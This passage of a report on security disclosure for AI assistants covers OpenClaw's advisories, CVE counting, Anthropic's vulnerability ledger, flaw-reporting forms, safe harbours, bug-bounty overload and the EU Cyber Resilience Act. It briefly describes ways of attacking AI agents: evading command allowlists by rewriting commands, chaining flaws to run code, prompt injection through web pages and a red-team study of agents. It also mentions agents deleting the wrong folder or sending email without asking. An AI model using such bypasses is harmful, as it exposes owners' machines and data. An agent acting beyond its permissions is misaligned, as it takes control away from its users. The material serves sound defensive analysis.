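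The last two dates come from OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). The university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks, but it told people to update and replace their tokens. That is more useful advice than users of most hosted assistants have received.

The repair was fast, but users had only two days to install it before the attack method became public. SecurityScorecard's data suggest that many did not. According to its report, 78% of the exposed control pages still carried the Clawdbot or Moltbot name in early February. These copies presumably lacked the fix, which came with the first release named OpenClaw. Some may have been abandoned experiments, and people who put the control page online may be less careful than most owners. Even so, these copies illustrate the danger to slow updaters described in the worked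 model of an installed assistant.

### Where 470 flaws lay

The fullest study of the advisories comes from Texas A&M University. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 of them, dated from 31 January to 15 April. They arrived in three waves:

- 73 from 31 January to 16 February, in a coordinated audit
- 150 from 17 to 28 February, while developers were still merging the first repairs
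- 247 from March to 15 April, as more researchers joined in

The third wave was the largest, but the second was the fastest. Advisories appeared at about four a day in the first wave, twelve in the second and five in the third.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages from chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
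| Tools the agent calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills (add-on instructions) | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Most of the flaws in handling incoming messages had a simpler cause. OpenClaw supports 15 chat services and checks whether a sender is on the owner's list of approved senders. In many cases it checked a detail that senders could change, so a stranger could pass as someone the owner trusted.

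The command rules failed because OpenClaw identified commands by their text, and the same command can be written in many ways. An attacker could split it across lines, shorten one of its options, or call it through busybox, a program that contains many others. Each trick got its own advisory, although all of them exploited the same mistaken assumption, so the 77 advisories represent fewer than 77 independent mistakes.

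Individual severity scores can understate the risk of flaws used together. Suwansathit and colleagues traced how an attacker could combine three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high in its advisory, to run programs on the owner's computer without logging in. They attribute this to a design in which each part of the software makes its own trust decisions, so repairing one part leaves the next exposed.

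Only 11 advisories concerned the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. The policy excludes most prompt injection reports, so few of them could become advisories. The low count therefore doesn't show that OpenClaw resists prompt injection well.

### How many reports the project rejected

OpenClaw's maintainers counted 1,309 reports received through GitHub from 10 January to 30 April. They had published 535 (41%) and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. The remaining 28 were presumably still open. Suwansathit and colleagues describe their 470 advisories as "filed", but that number fits the project's count of published advisories.

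Reports that GitHub showed as critical had the highest rejection rate. Of these 109 reports, the project published 14 and closed 95. Steinberger gives examples of bad reports, such as one that argued only that the agent runs commands. Others complained about the risks of a dangerous optional mode, or about misuse of the token by someone who already had it. Other open-source projects had similar trouble, and the download tool curl ended its bug bounty in January.

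These examples are convincing, but a report can be marked "invalid" without being mistaken. A working prompt injection attack, for example, could fall outside the policy. The project judges reports about its own software, and outsiders can't read the ones it closed, so they can't tell how many of the 746 described a danger to users. The published total is firmer evidence because the maintainers accepted that something was wrong in each of those cases.

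Steinberger has also objected to how researchers portray OpenClaw's settings. In the February study *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He complained that they had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get. His complaint about the disabled guardrails, which the researchers later acknowledged, is fair. His complaint about the sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw's own policy listed "off" as the sandbox default.

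He says the project has since become harder to attack. It moved functions out of the core program, tightened its lists of permitted senders and commands, and gave releases a second reviewer. Some of these changes took features away from ordinary users. He also says the project now receives far fewer reports, and he credits the hardening. He may be right, but the number would also fall if researchers lost interest or learned which reports the project refuses.

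### Why advisories and CVEs give different totals

Anyone searching only for CVEs would have seen a small part of this record. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) found in *ASTELD* that public trackers listed just over ten CVEs and just over 100 advisories for OpenClaw by April, while security companies gave larger totals under other counting rules. Suwansathit and colleagues had counted 470 advisories by mid-April.

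Part of the difference is delay. One flaw let an attacker connect to the gateway without the usual check on their device. The project fixed it in version 2026.2.2, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 February. The CVE record, with a critical severity score of 9.8, followed on 5 March, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026). Security software that relied on CVEs would have missed the flaw for the 16 days in between.

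The project also doesn't write all of its own CVE records. VulnCheck, an outside security company, supplied the record for another OpenClaw flaw (GCVE, 2026). So the number of the project's advisories that become CVEs depends partly on how much work outsiders choose to do.

Totals can also be too high if they include withdrawn entries. GitHub's database has two entries for CVE-2026-25253, so such a total would count that flaw twice. OSV's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) preserves the first, which GitHub published early on 2 February and withdrew as a duplicate about 20 hours later. The accepted advisory appeared in GitHub's database about three hours after that.

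Few owners could have kept up with this record, since the project published almost five advisories a day. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue that ordinary people often can't understand security reports, don't know what to do about them, or lack the skills to do it. They base this on reasoning rather than measurement, but it is plausible. If it is right, an open record mainly informs experts, who then have to warn everyone else.

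### Anthropic's ledger of other people's flaws

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search widely used open-source software for vulnerabilities. It reports them privately to the maintainers and tracks them on a public page. It is hard for the company to show that it has found a flaw without helping attackers exploit it.

Its solution is a hash, a string of characters computed from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes three stages:

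1. Anthropic writes up the flaw, including the project, the location in the code and the steps to reproduce it, and publishes only the hash and a date.
2. After it has told the maintainers, it adds the severity, the date of discovery and the status of the report.
3. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the name of the project and the document itself. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

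If a document matches its hash in the ledger, that proves Anthropic has not changed it since posting the hash. The match does not confirm the listed date, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. An outsider would need an older copy of the ledger to check that day. Hashes also cannot show that the ledger is complete, because a flaw that Anthropic never entered has no hash.

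On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the whole programme:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls the 5,087 reported flaws "disclosed", meaning it told the maintainers, not the public. It sent 3,225 of them directly, without review by an outside company, so some may be false alarms. The security companies had also confirmed thousands of flaws that nobody had yet reported to maintainers, because people could not check and report them as fast as the models found them.

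Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the reported flaws, though many reports may have been recent and Anthropic notes that patches take time. The projects had issued 733 identifiers (230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories), and one flaw can have both. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some fixed a flaw without publishing one. The public record therefore depends on what each project chooses to announce, even in a programme designed for openness.

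The ledger also shows that such totals are unstable. Three of them, including the number of reported flaws, fell between October and November because Anthropic had discovered that many of its findings were duplicates and stopped counting those, along with some it had withdrawn. It explained the change on the page and keeps the old hashes in the ledger.

### Whether AI vendors are as open about their own products

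No major AI vendor appears to publish a comparable ledger for its own assistant. Anthropic's ledger covers only open-source software. The Claude Desktop flaw that Noma Security reported still had no CVE two months after the final fix. Anthropic sometimes publishes a record, as it did for Claude Code in August, but users can't see what share of accepted reports lead to one.

Incentives probably explain some of the contrast. Publishing a flaw in someone else's program doesn't lose Anthropic customers, and it advertises what Anthropic's models can do, so the cost of publishing in the earlier model, *R*, is close to zero or even negative. Publishing a flaw in Claude has the opposite effect.

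Vendors can reasonably argue against publishing every flaw they fix in a hosted assistant. They can repair the assistant for everyone at once, which Anthropic can't do for open-source software, and a long list of fixed flaws might hide the few warnings that require action. Details of an old flaw could also help attackers look for a related one on the same servers.

This reply doesn't cover desktop apps, browser extensions and coding tools, which users install themselves. It is also incomplete for hosted products. For example, planted memories could remain after Copilot was repaired.

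Publishing hashes could meet part of the objection. When a vendor accepts a report of a flaw in its assistant, it could publish a hash of the report, then publish the report itself after fixing the flaw. Attackers would learn almost nothing before the fix, and users could later see how long the flaw had been open. If Microsoft had published a hash for the Copilot flaw in December 2025, nobody would have had to rely on Varonis for the date Microsoft learned of it. Vendors might still need to withhold some technical details, and they could omit embarrassing cases unless someone else checked the list.

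### What a count of advisories measures

A flaw gets an advisory only if someone finds it, reports it and persuades the vendor, and the vendor then publishes one. The number of advisories for a product therefore depends on these steps as well as on how many flaws the product has.

In a hypothetical example, an open-source agent has 500 flaws. Researchers find 300 of them, and the project publishes 270. A closed assistant has 1,000 flaws, but outsiders find only 100 and the vendor publishes 20. Someone who chose the product with fewer advisories would pick the closed assistant, which has twice as many flaws.

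OpenClaw had nearly every trait that raises a product's advisory count. Anyone could read its code, it was the most talked-about agent of the winter, and Steinberger called every CVE against it "a career trophy". Muse also had many users and serious flaws, but two of those flaws became known only through leaks and internal documents. The lack of an advisory for them is not evidence that Muse was safer.

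A lack of advisories can be weak evidence of security, as OpenClaw's history shows. In February, Suwansathit and colleagues found no advisories for its host computer, its link to the model provider or communication between agents. By mid-April, they had found six across these three parts. The parts may have changed in that time, but researchers had also had longer to examine them.

After allowing for duplicates, the 535 advisories set a minimum for the number of flaws the software once had. That minimum is high for a program with access to people's messages and files, so the count still isn't a sign of good security. Having few advisories sets only a low minimum, and a product's true number of flaws could be almost anything above it.

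The details in public advisories are more useful than the number of advisories. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, used 446 OpenClaw advisories to test tools that search code for vulnerabilities. They wrote new search rules from 229 of the advisories and tested them on the other 217, which they collected after finishing the rules. One tool, CodeQL, found 13.8% of the flaws in this second group with its standard security rules and 75.1% with the new ones, though the new rules also raised many false alarms on current code. Other agent developers can use such rules to look for the same mistakes in their own software. Nobody outside Meta or OpenAI could build a similar test from the flaws in Muse or ChatGPT, because neither the code nor a full list of fixes is public.

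## Why findings go unreported or unread

A flaw stays out of the public record, and leaves little trace, if its finder never reports it or nobody reads the report. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. That is an informed guess, and nobody seems to have a figure. There is better evidence about the obstacles people face when they try to report flaws.

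### Finding somewhere to report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, some belonging to AI developers, some to coordinators such as CERT/CC, and some to public databases of AI failures. It also draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations, held between June and August 2025.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and the forms range from 7 fields to 53. The table shows eight of them.

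| Reporting system | Anonymous reports | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | No | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google, AI products | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, harmful content | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| CERT/CC | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI) | No | 15 | 53 |

Many of the AI researchers did not know about these reporting channels, including those run by OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Those who did know about the channels were often unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish their findings later.

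This evidence comes from interviews, and the paper doesn't include a count for "many." The experts also weren't a random sample; 14 were academics, and 12 of those came from universities where the paper's authors work. But ordinary users of ChatGPT or Gemini probably know less about flaw reporting than people who agree to discuss it for a research project.

Finders wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Developers said they needed to know which version of a model was involved and whether the finder had used it through a website, an app or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only Google and CERT/CC ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients use that information to decide what to handle first.

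### One flaw, several vendors

Reporting is harder when a flaw affects more than one product. Suppose a researcher finds text that hijacks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini when it appears on a web page. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so the researcher has to report it to all three companies.

The three vendors' forms have 26 to 39 fields in total, by the table's counts. Adding the form for CERT/CC, which could look for other affected products, raises the total to 49 to 68. Most of the answers will be the same, but the forms classify flaws differently, so the researcher can't simply copy them all across. Three sets of reviewers may then ask questions, and each vendor has its own terms on publication. Anthropic's rule against revealing even that a flaw exists could, if read literally, stop the researcher from warning Google.

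A responsible person who finds a flaw might want to notify a dozen organisations, and filling in the forms could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Gal Weizman reported one browser attack to five vendors, but he works for a security company, and a volunteer might well stop after the first form.

Reporting a shared flaw to only one company can leave some users worse off. If a researcher tells only OpenAI about a flaw that also affects Claude and Gemini, OpenAI may fix ChatGPT and agree to a publication date. The published details would then show attackers how to hijack the other two products, whose makers had no warning.

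### A shared form

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form, also called FLARE-AI, to deal with this. Anyone can use it to report any kind of AI flaw. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four types the report falls into.

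| | Someone could misuse it | No misuse involved |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The right-hand column allows for cases that vendors' security programmes tend to leave out, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder when no attacker is involved.

If someone answers yes to the third question, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to prove that a model produced it. Of the existing systems compared, only the AI Incident Database had such guidance on its form, though Google directs people to a separate legal channel.

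After that, the form shows only the questions that fit the case. It requires six answers and has up to 30 fields for people who can supply more. Someone who doesn't know which model a product uses can say so. The form produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The site keeps no copy by default, and the finder can download the file without sending it to anyone. Finders who want to send it choose from a list of developers, coordinators and databases. The form preselects those that match the products named.

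In the example, the researcher would fill in one form naming three products, and all three vendors would receive the same report. Each vendor would still decide on scope, payment and publication for itself.

FLARE-AI is in limited use. At its launch on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues described it as a live demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For other organisations, it produced only the report file and a list of suggested recipients. One working connection is to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC staff can examine these reports, check whether other vendors' products share the weakness, assign CVEs and publish a notice. No count of the reports sent through FLARE-AI has been published.

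There is no evidence yet that the reporting form makes people report more flaws. In the tests so far, security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. These tests revealed smaller obstacles. For example, a field labelled "policy violations" seemed to ask reporters to admit wrongdoing, so the designers changed it to "potential policy violations".

### Legal risk and account bans

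Finders have some reason to be nervous about such an admission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access, and companies can sue under it for their losses. Someone with a ChatGPT account may plainly use ChatGPT, but it is much less clear whether they may send it a prompt that makes it reveal another person's mail.

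In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, which the policy defines as testing for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. CyberScoop treats this change as the model for later promises by companies. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also doesn't clearly cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice, since such advice may not count as a security flaw.

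Copyright law creates a separate risk because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one of them protects good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption for people who test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused it that October on the Copyright Office's advice.

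The US Copyright Office refused to grant an exemption from section 1201 for research into harmful AI behaviour. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from vendors' control over their own platforms, for example through account suspensions, and that an exemption would not remove them. Although the decision did not make AI research illegal, it left people who study harmful behaviour with less protection than people who study security flaws.

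A few months earlier, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) had also focused on suspensions, arguing that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A company's terms of service typically let it close an account without going to court. A closure ends a researcher's project, and an ordinary user may lose years of chats.

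#### What a safe harbour can promise

Vendors can remove much of this risk themselves by giving permission in advance, but most of those in the study by Piao and colleagues offered no safe harbour. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, published a standard text for them to adopt. HackerOne (2026) says that organisations adopting its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor commit to:

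- treat good-faith AI research as authorised
- take no legal action over it
- exempt researchers, within limits, from terms of service that would forbid the tests
- support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them

The exemption from terms of service deals with the obstacle the Copyright Office had identified. HackerOne's lawyer told CyberScoop that the text builds on the Justice Department's policy. The text covers AI safety research as well as security research.

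The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. A company that builds a travel assistant on another firm's model can authorise tests of its own software, but not of the model. Since many consumer products depend on someone else's model, a researcher may need a promise from both companies and have it from only one. The text is also optional, and HackerOne named no company that had adopted it.

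According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*, some privacy laws leave it unclear whether a test that exposes real customers' data counts as a data breach, which a company may have to report. Clear written authorisation may help distinguish a researcher's test from a theft, but it doesn't protect everyone who claims to be a researcher. Under *Safe Harbor*, HackerOne's older standard for security research, someone who uses a flaw for extortion is not acting in good faith.

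#### How many people the law deters

In a survey about ordinary software, published in 2016 by a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor. The answers predate the Justice Department's policy and record what researchers thought might deter them, rather than what did.

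The case that weak protection deters outside researchers from reporting AI flaws rests mainly on argument. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which has 34 authors, called for better protection, but the same few people appear repeatedly in this literature. Shayne Longpre, for example, co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 appeals and led the work on FLARE-AI. The group knows the field well and may be right about the deterrent, but it has not measured the effect.

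### Money, publication and earlier refusals

In a study published in 2023, Omer Akgul and other researchers surveyed and interviewed people who regularly hunt for bugs. Rewards were among the most important benefits the bug hunters named. The most serious difficulty was poor communication, including vendors who did not respond and disputes over reports. The study covered bug bounties in general. Nobody appears to have tested whether a $500 reward from OpenAI's safety programme, or the $100 that Anthropic paid Aonan Guan, leads people to keep the next AI flaw to themselves.

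Bounty terms can also keep a finding from users after the vendor has received it. Apple's programme, which mainly covers its devices and operating systems rather than AI assistants, denies any reward to a finder who publishes a flaw before Apple has released a fix. Apple normally decides on the reward only after the fix, so if the fix is slow, the finder must choose between warning users and being paid. This trade-off is usual in coordinated disclosure, and Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. The terms create an incentive to stay quiet, but they don't show how many finders do so because of it.

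Organisations that don't depend on bounties for income have more freedom. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, promises developers advance notice of serious flaws when that is likely to reduce harm. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also preserves Transluce's freedom to publish, partly to keep pressure on developers to fix flaws.

Some finders could sell a flaw instead of reporting it, though this explanation has the weakest evidence. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog post *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025) accuses Apple of fixing flaws silently without paying, and advises people to sell them elsewhere. Alfredo Pesoli, whose company Bynario found a serious macOS flaw in 2026, put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. That is the finder's own estimate, and Pesoli was trying to report the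 flaw to Apple, not sell it.

No comparable price for a flaw in an AI assistant seems to be public. A flaw in a hosted assistant may be worth less to a buyer, because the vendor can fix it for all users at once. But the highest listed payment in OpenAI's safety programme is $7,500, so a buyer would not need to offer much to compete.

Earlier refusals might also discourage people from reporting flaws, and the survey of bug hunters makes this plausible. The published AI cases can't show how often this happens, because anyone who gave up after a refusal would not have written about it. GitHub closed Guan's report and Opera closed Brave's, but both finders persisted.

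### When reports outnumber reviewers

The opposite problem is that a programme receives more reports than its staff can read. The best record of this comes from curl, a free tool for transferring data that Apple, Microsoft and many others include in their products. Curl isn't an AI product, but its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in unusual detail about the reports it receives.

During 2025, people increasingly used AI to write long, convincing reports of flaws that did not exist and sent them to the curl project. The maintainers added a question about AI use to the report form, but people soon stopped answering it honestly. The maintainers also banned offenders, who could return under a new name. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none described a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The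 project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports had stopped being a problem, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all involved AI. Between 15% and 16% described a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, before the surge in junk reports. Because both the number of reports and the share that were valid had risen since 2025, there were more than twice as many real flaws to repair.

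The end of the bounty may have contributed to the change, since people with no hope of payment have less reason to send guesses. But AI tools also improved over the same months, and curl changed its reporting platform twice. When Stenberg polled other open-source maintainers, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, but it suggests that better tools explain at least part of the change.

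Some of the remaining reports were useful. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described an ordinary bug with no security effect, according to Stenberg (2026). In one batch of 45 AI findings, 36 were ordinary bugs and about 11% were vulnerabilities. One finding suggested a change that would have created the weakness it described. A reviewer has to understand each finding before knowing which kind it is, so rejecting an honest mistake can take as long as confirming a real flaw.

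#### A month without reports

In July 2026, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) describes a feeling of relief within days, and the team used the time to rest and work on neglected features. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it.

The pause carried a risk. The CVE Program warned the project, which assigns its own CVEs, that the program's rules require a response within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg accepted that the project's supervising body might have to step in, but it didn't need to. He thought attackers were unlikely to have gained from the pause, but in August he could not yet know.

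In the autumn, the project brought a release forward by several weeks because of a single report. The release, due on 14 October, was to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one that the project rated high, only its third with that rating since 2021. If the finder had tried to submit that report in early July, during the pause on submissions, they would have had to wait a month. The pause may still have been a good decision, because maintainers who never rest may burn out and read every report less well.

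### How the large companies responded

The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes one week in the summer of 2026 when Microsoft announced record payments, news emerged that Apple had capped submissions, and Google changed its prices. The table adds the year's other main changes.

| Programme | Response | Share of reports that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| curl | No payments after January; no reports in July | 15–16% in spring |
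| Microsoft | Wider scope, record payments | No figure |
| Apple | Cap on open reports from June | No figure |
| GitHub | Separate public and private bounties from July | No figure |
| Google, Android and Chrome | Less for routine flaws, top rewards for novel ones | No figure |
| Google, open-source software | No reports of product flaws from 1 October | "Vast majority" of automated reports invalid |

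None of these figures covers an AI assistant alone, though Microsoft's total includes Copilot. The closest is from OpenClaw, whose maintainers closed 57% of reports as invalid.

#### Microsoft paid more in total and less for each report

Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The year before, it paid $17 million to 344 researchers (Microsoft, 2025). Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* lists 1,469 eligible reports for that year.

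The number of eligible reports rose by 72%, but total payments rose by only about 18%, so the average payment fell from roughly $11,600 to $7,900. AI may have helped people find more of the smaller flaws, which would fit Microsoft's account of an AI-driven increase. But the company had also widened its scope, so the two years are not quite comparable. The figures also leave out reports that Microsoft rejected, so they don't show how much noise its reviewers dealt with.

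#### Apple's cap stopped a real finding

Apple limits how many security reports each researcher can have open at once, but it hasn't said what the limit is. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, Apple confirmed to the Financial Times that researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days or ask for a larger quota.

Bynario, Pesoli's seven-person company in Milan, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. One was in Screen Sharing, which lets someone control a Mac remotely. If the owner had turned on an old type of password login, an attacker could create files with full administrative powers. Bynario could not report the flaw because the company had reached Apple's cap on open bug-bounty reports. Ticong (2026) writes in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* that Apple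 later contacted the company, and that Apple's advisories for two versions of macOS credit Pesoli and two other people for CVE-2026-43760.

Accounts differ on how many reports Bynario had sent before the cap stopped it. The Next Web says 50 in three weeks. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) says eight in 2025 and five in 2026, which is more specific and fits better with Ticong's description of the 50 as things the company had found. Stopping someone who has filed 50 reports in three weeks is an ordinary way to manage volume, but a cap that stops a small company after five reports in a year will probably stop other careful finders too.

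The outcome was good in this case, but Bynario had a newspaper's attention. A finder without press attention would have depended on Apple granting a request for more quota.

#### Google and GitHub changed who gets paid

Google reduced rewards for Android and Chrome flaws that AI can now find easily and kept the highest ones for new and difficult attacks. It dropped bonuses for methods that it said "AI has made almost routine", and asked for short demonstrations instead of long descriptions. Anyone can still submit a report, but routine flaws can still do harm. Many exposures in consumer AI products, such as Codeway's open database, came from simple mistakes. If AI vendors copied Google's approach, their lowest rewards would go to the kind of flaw that has exposed the most people.

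Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google went further, suspending its open-source bounty for flaws in products such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular, and promising an update in early 2027. Google still pays for security improvements to the code. Keverenge (2026) points out in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had warned in March about invented and trivial AI reports, while also promoting AI as a way to find bugs. These positions are compatible because Google's own engineers can check what their tools find before anyone else has to read it, whereas outsiders can submit a model's output without checking it.

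Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that GitHub split its program into a public and a private scheme, and Ticong adds that a researcher's track record determines their initial access. Past accuracy is a sensible guide to the next report, but relying on it puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A person who finds a weak default in an assistant they use every day is nearly always a newcomer.

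### What a filter costs

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 150 are real, about the same share as at curl. If its staff can read roughly 300, the choice of filter affects how many of the real ones they see.

If a programme receives 1,000 reports and 150 describe real flaws, a filter that checks each report for a working demonstration might remove 80% of the false reports and mistakenly remove 10% of the real ones. That would leave 170 false reports and 135 real ones. The staff could read all 305, and the programme would lose 15 real reports. If it instead accepted 305 reports without regard to quality, it would keep only about 46 real ones and lose 104.

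A cap on each researcher's reports falls somewhere between the two. It works well if the people who file the most reports are also the least careful, but badly if they are small companies with good tools. Apple presumably knows which is true of the reports it receives, but it hasn't published the numbers.

If the filter discards a valid report, someone else may report the same flaw later, but an attacker may find it first. Stenberg therefore expects criminals to benefit while maintainers catch up.

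The most promising filters make proof easy to check. Apple places secret markers called Target Flags in its systems, which researchers can obtain only if their attack works, so a report with the right marker needs little argument. Apple stops processing reports for 180 days from researchers who repeatedly send unchecked AI findings, but it still accepts reports from them that contain a Target Flag. An AI vendor could similarly put a secret phrase in the mailbox of a test account. Anyone who made the assistant reveal the phrase would have shown that the attack works.

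Such a marker would not help a parent who notices that an assistant remembers a child's conversations, or a user whose agent sends an email without asking, because neither has an attack to demonstrate. But a reviewer can check a default setting in minutes by opening a new account, so vendors have little reason to demand a working exploit before they read that kind of report.

A shared form such as FLARE-AI would bring in more of these observations, but also more low-quality reports. One careless AI report could reach a dozen organisations as easily as a good one. Security researchers who tried the early versions worried about large numbers of near-identical reports and suggested that the software group reports with similar meanings. Grouping them would reduce the reading, but someone would still have to decide which vendor should act on each group.

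## What the law requires vendors to fix and disclose

A vendor that ships a risky default, or fixes a flaw without telling anyone, has often broken no law. Until now, companies have disclosed vulnerabilities mainly by choice, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready*. The European Union is changing that with the *Cyber Resilience Act*, or CRA (European Parliament and Council, 2024), which sets security rules for most software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU.

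The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and the duties on defaults, repairs and publication follow on 11 December 2027. Britain has a narrower law for connected devices, while American authorities mostly act after a data theft or a misleading claim.

### Which AI products the EU law covers

Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software depends mainly on where it runs. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, explains that the law covers downloaded apps and browser extensions but generally not web apps that people use only through a browser. The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the official guidance in July 2026 and published it in the Official Journal on 17 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026). The guidance is not binding,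 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

| Product | Covered by the CRA? |
|---|---|
| Desktop agent, AI browser or browser extension | Yes |
| Assistant's phone app | Yes, with the vendor's servers that it needs |
| Assistant used only on a website | Generally not |
| Talking toy | Yes, with stricter checks |
| Free agent that nobody makes money from | Mostly not |

The second and third rows can describe the same servers. If a phone app can't work without its maker's servers, the law treats those servers as part of the product. A person who opens the same assistant in a browser tab has no installed product for the law to cover. Microsoft listed only "Copilot Web" as affected by the flaw it fixed in August, so it could have argued that even the full CRA did not apply.

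When an app is built on another company's model, the law may not cover the model's remote processing, because it covers such processing only if the app's maker designed the software or had it designed. In *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued for a narrow reading, in which the law would cover cloud services only when they are integrated into a product.

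Free software falls outside the EU Cyber Resilience Act if nobody monetises it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, says that a donation link doesn't by itself make a project commercial. A foundation or company that gives such a project lasting support may be a "steward", which has lighter duties and faces no fines. The duties that apply to OpenClaw therefore depend on who controls its releases and whether they earn money from it.

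### What "secure by default" requires

From December 2027, manufacturers must supply products with "a secure by default configuration" and let users return to it. They may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Where applicable, they must switch on automatic security updates, let users opt out easily, and limit the data a product processes to what its purpose requires.

Manufacturers must use a risk assessment to work out which permissions an agent may have on first use, because the law doesn't list them. According to Orrick, the guidance doesn't let them judge the risk by their own tolerance for it, their commercial strategy or the cost. On the Commission's reading, a vendor should not choose a default based on the business it would lose by tightening it (*R* in the earlier model). A vendor could no longer justify a weak setting by calling it an acceptable trade-off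 for convenience, as GitHub's policy did.

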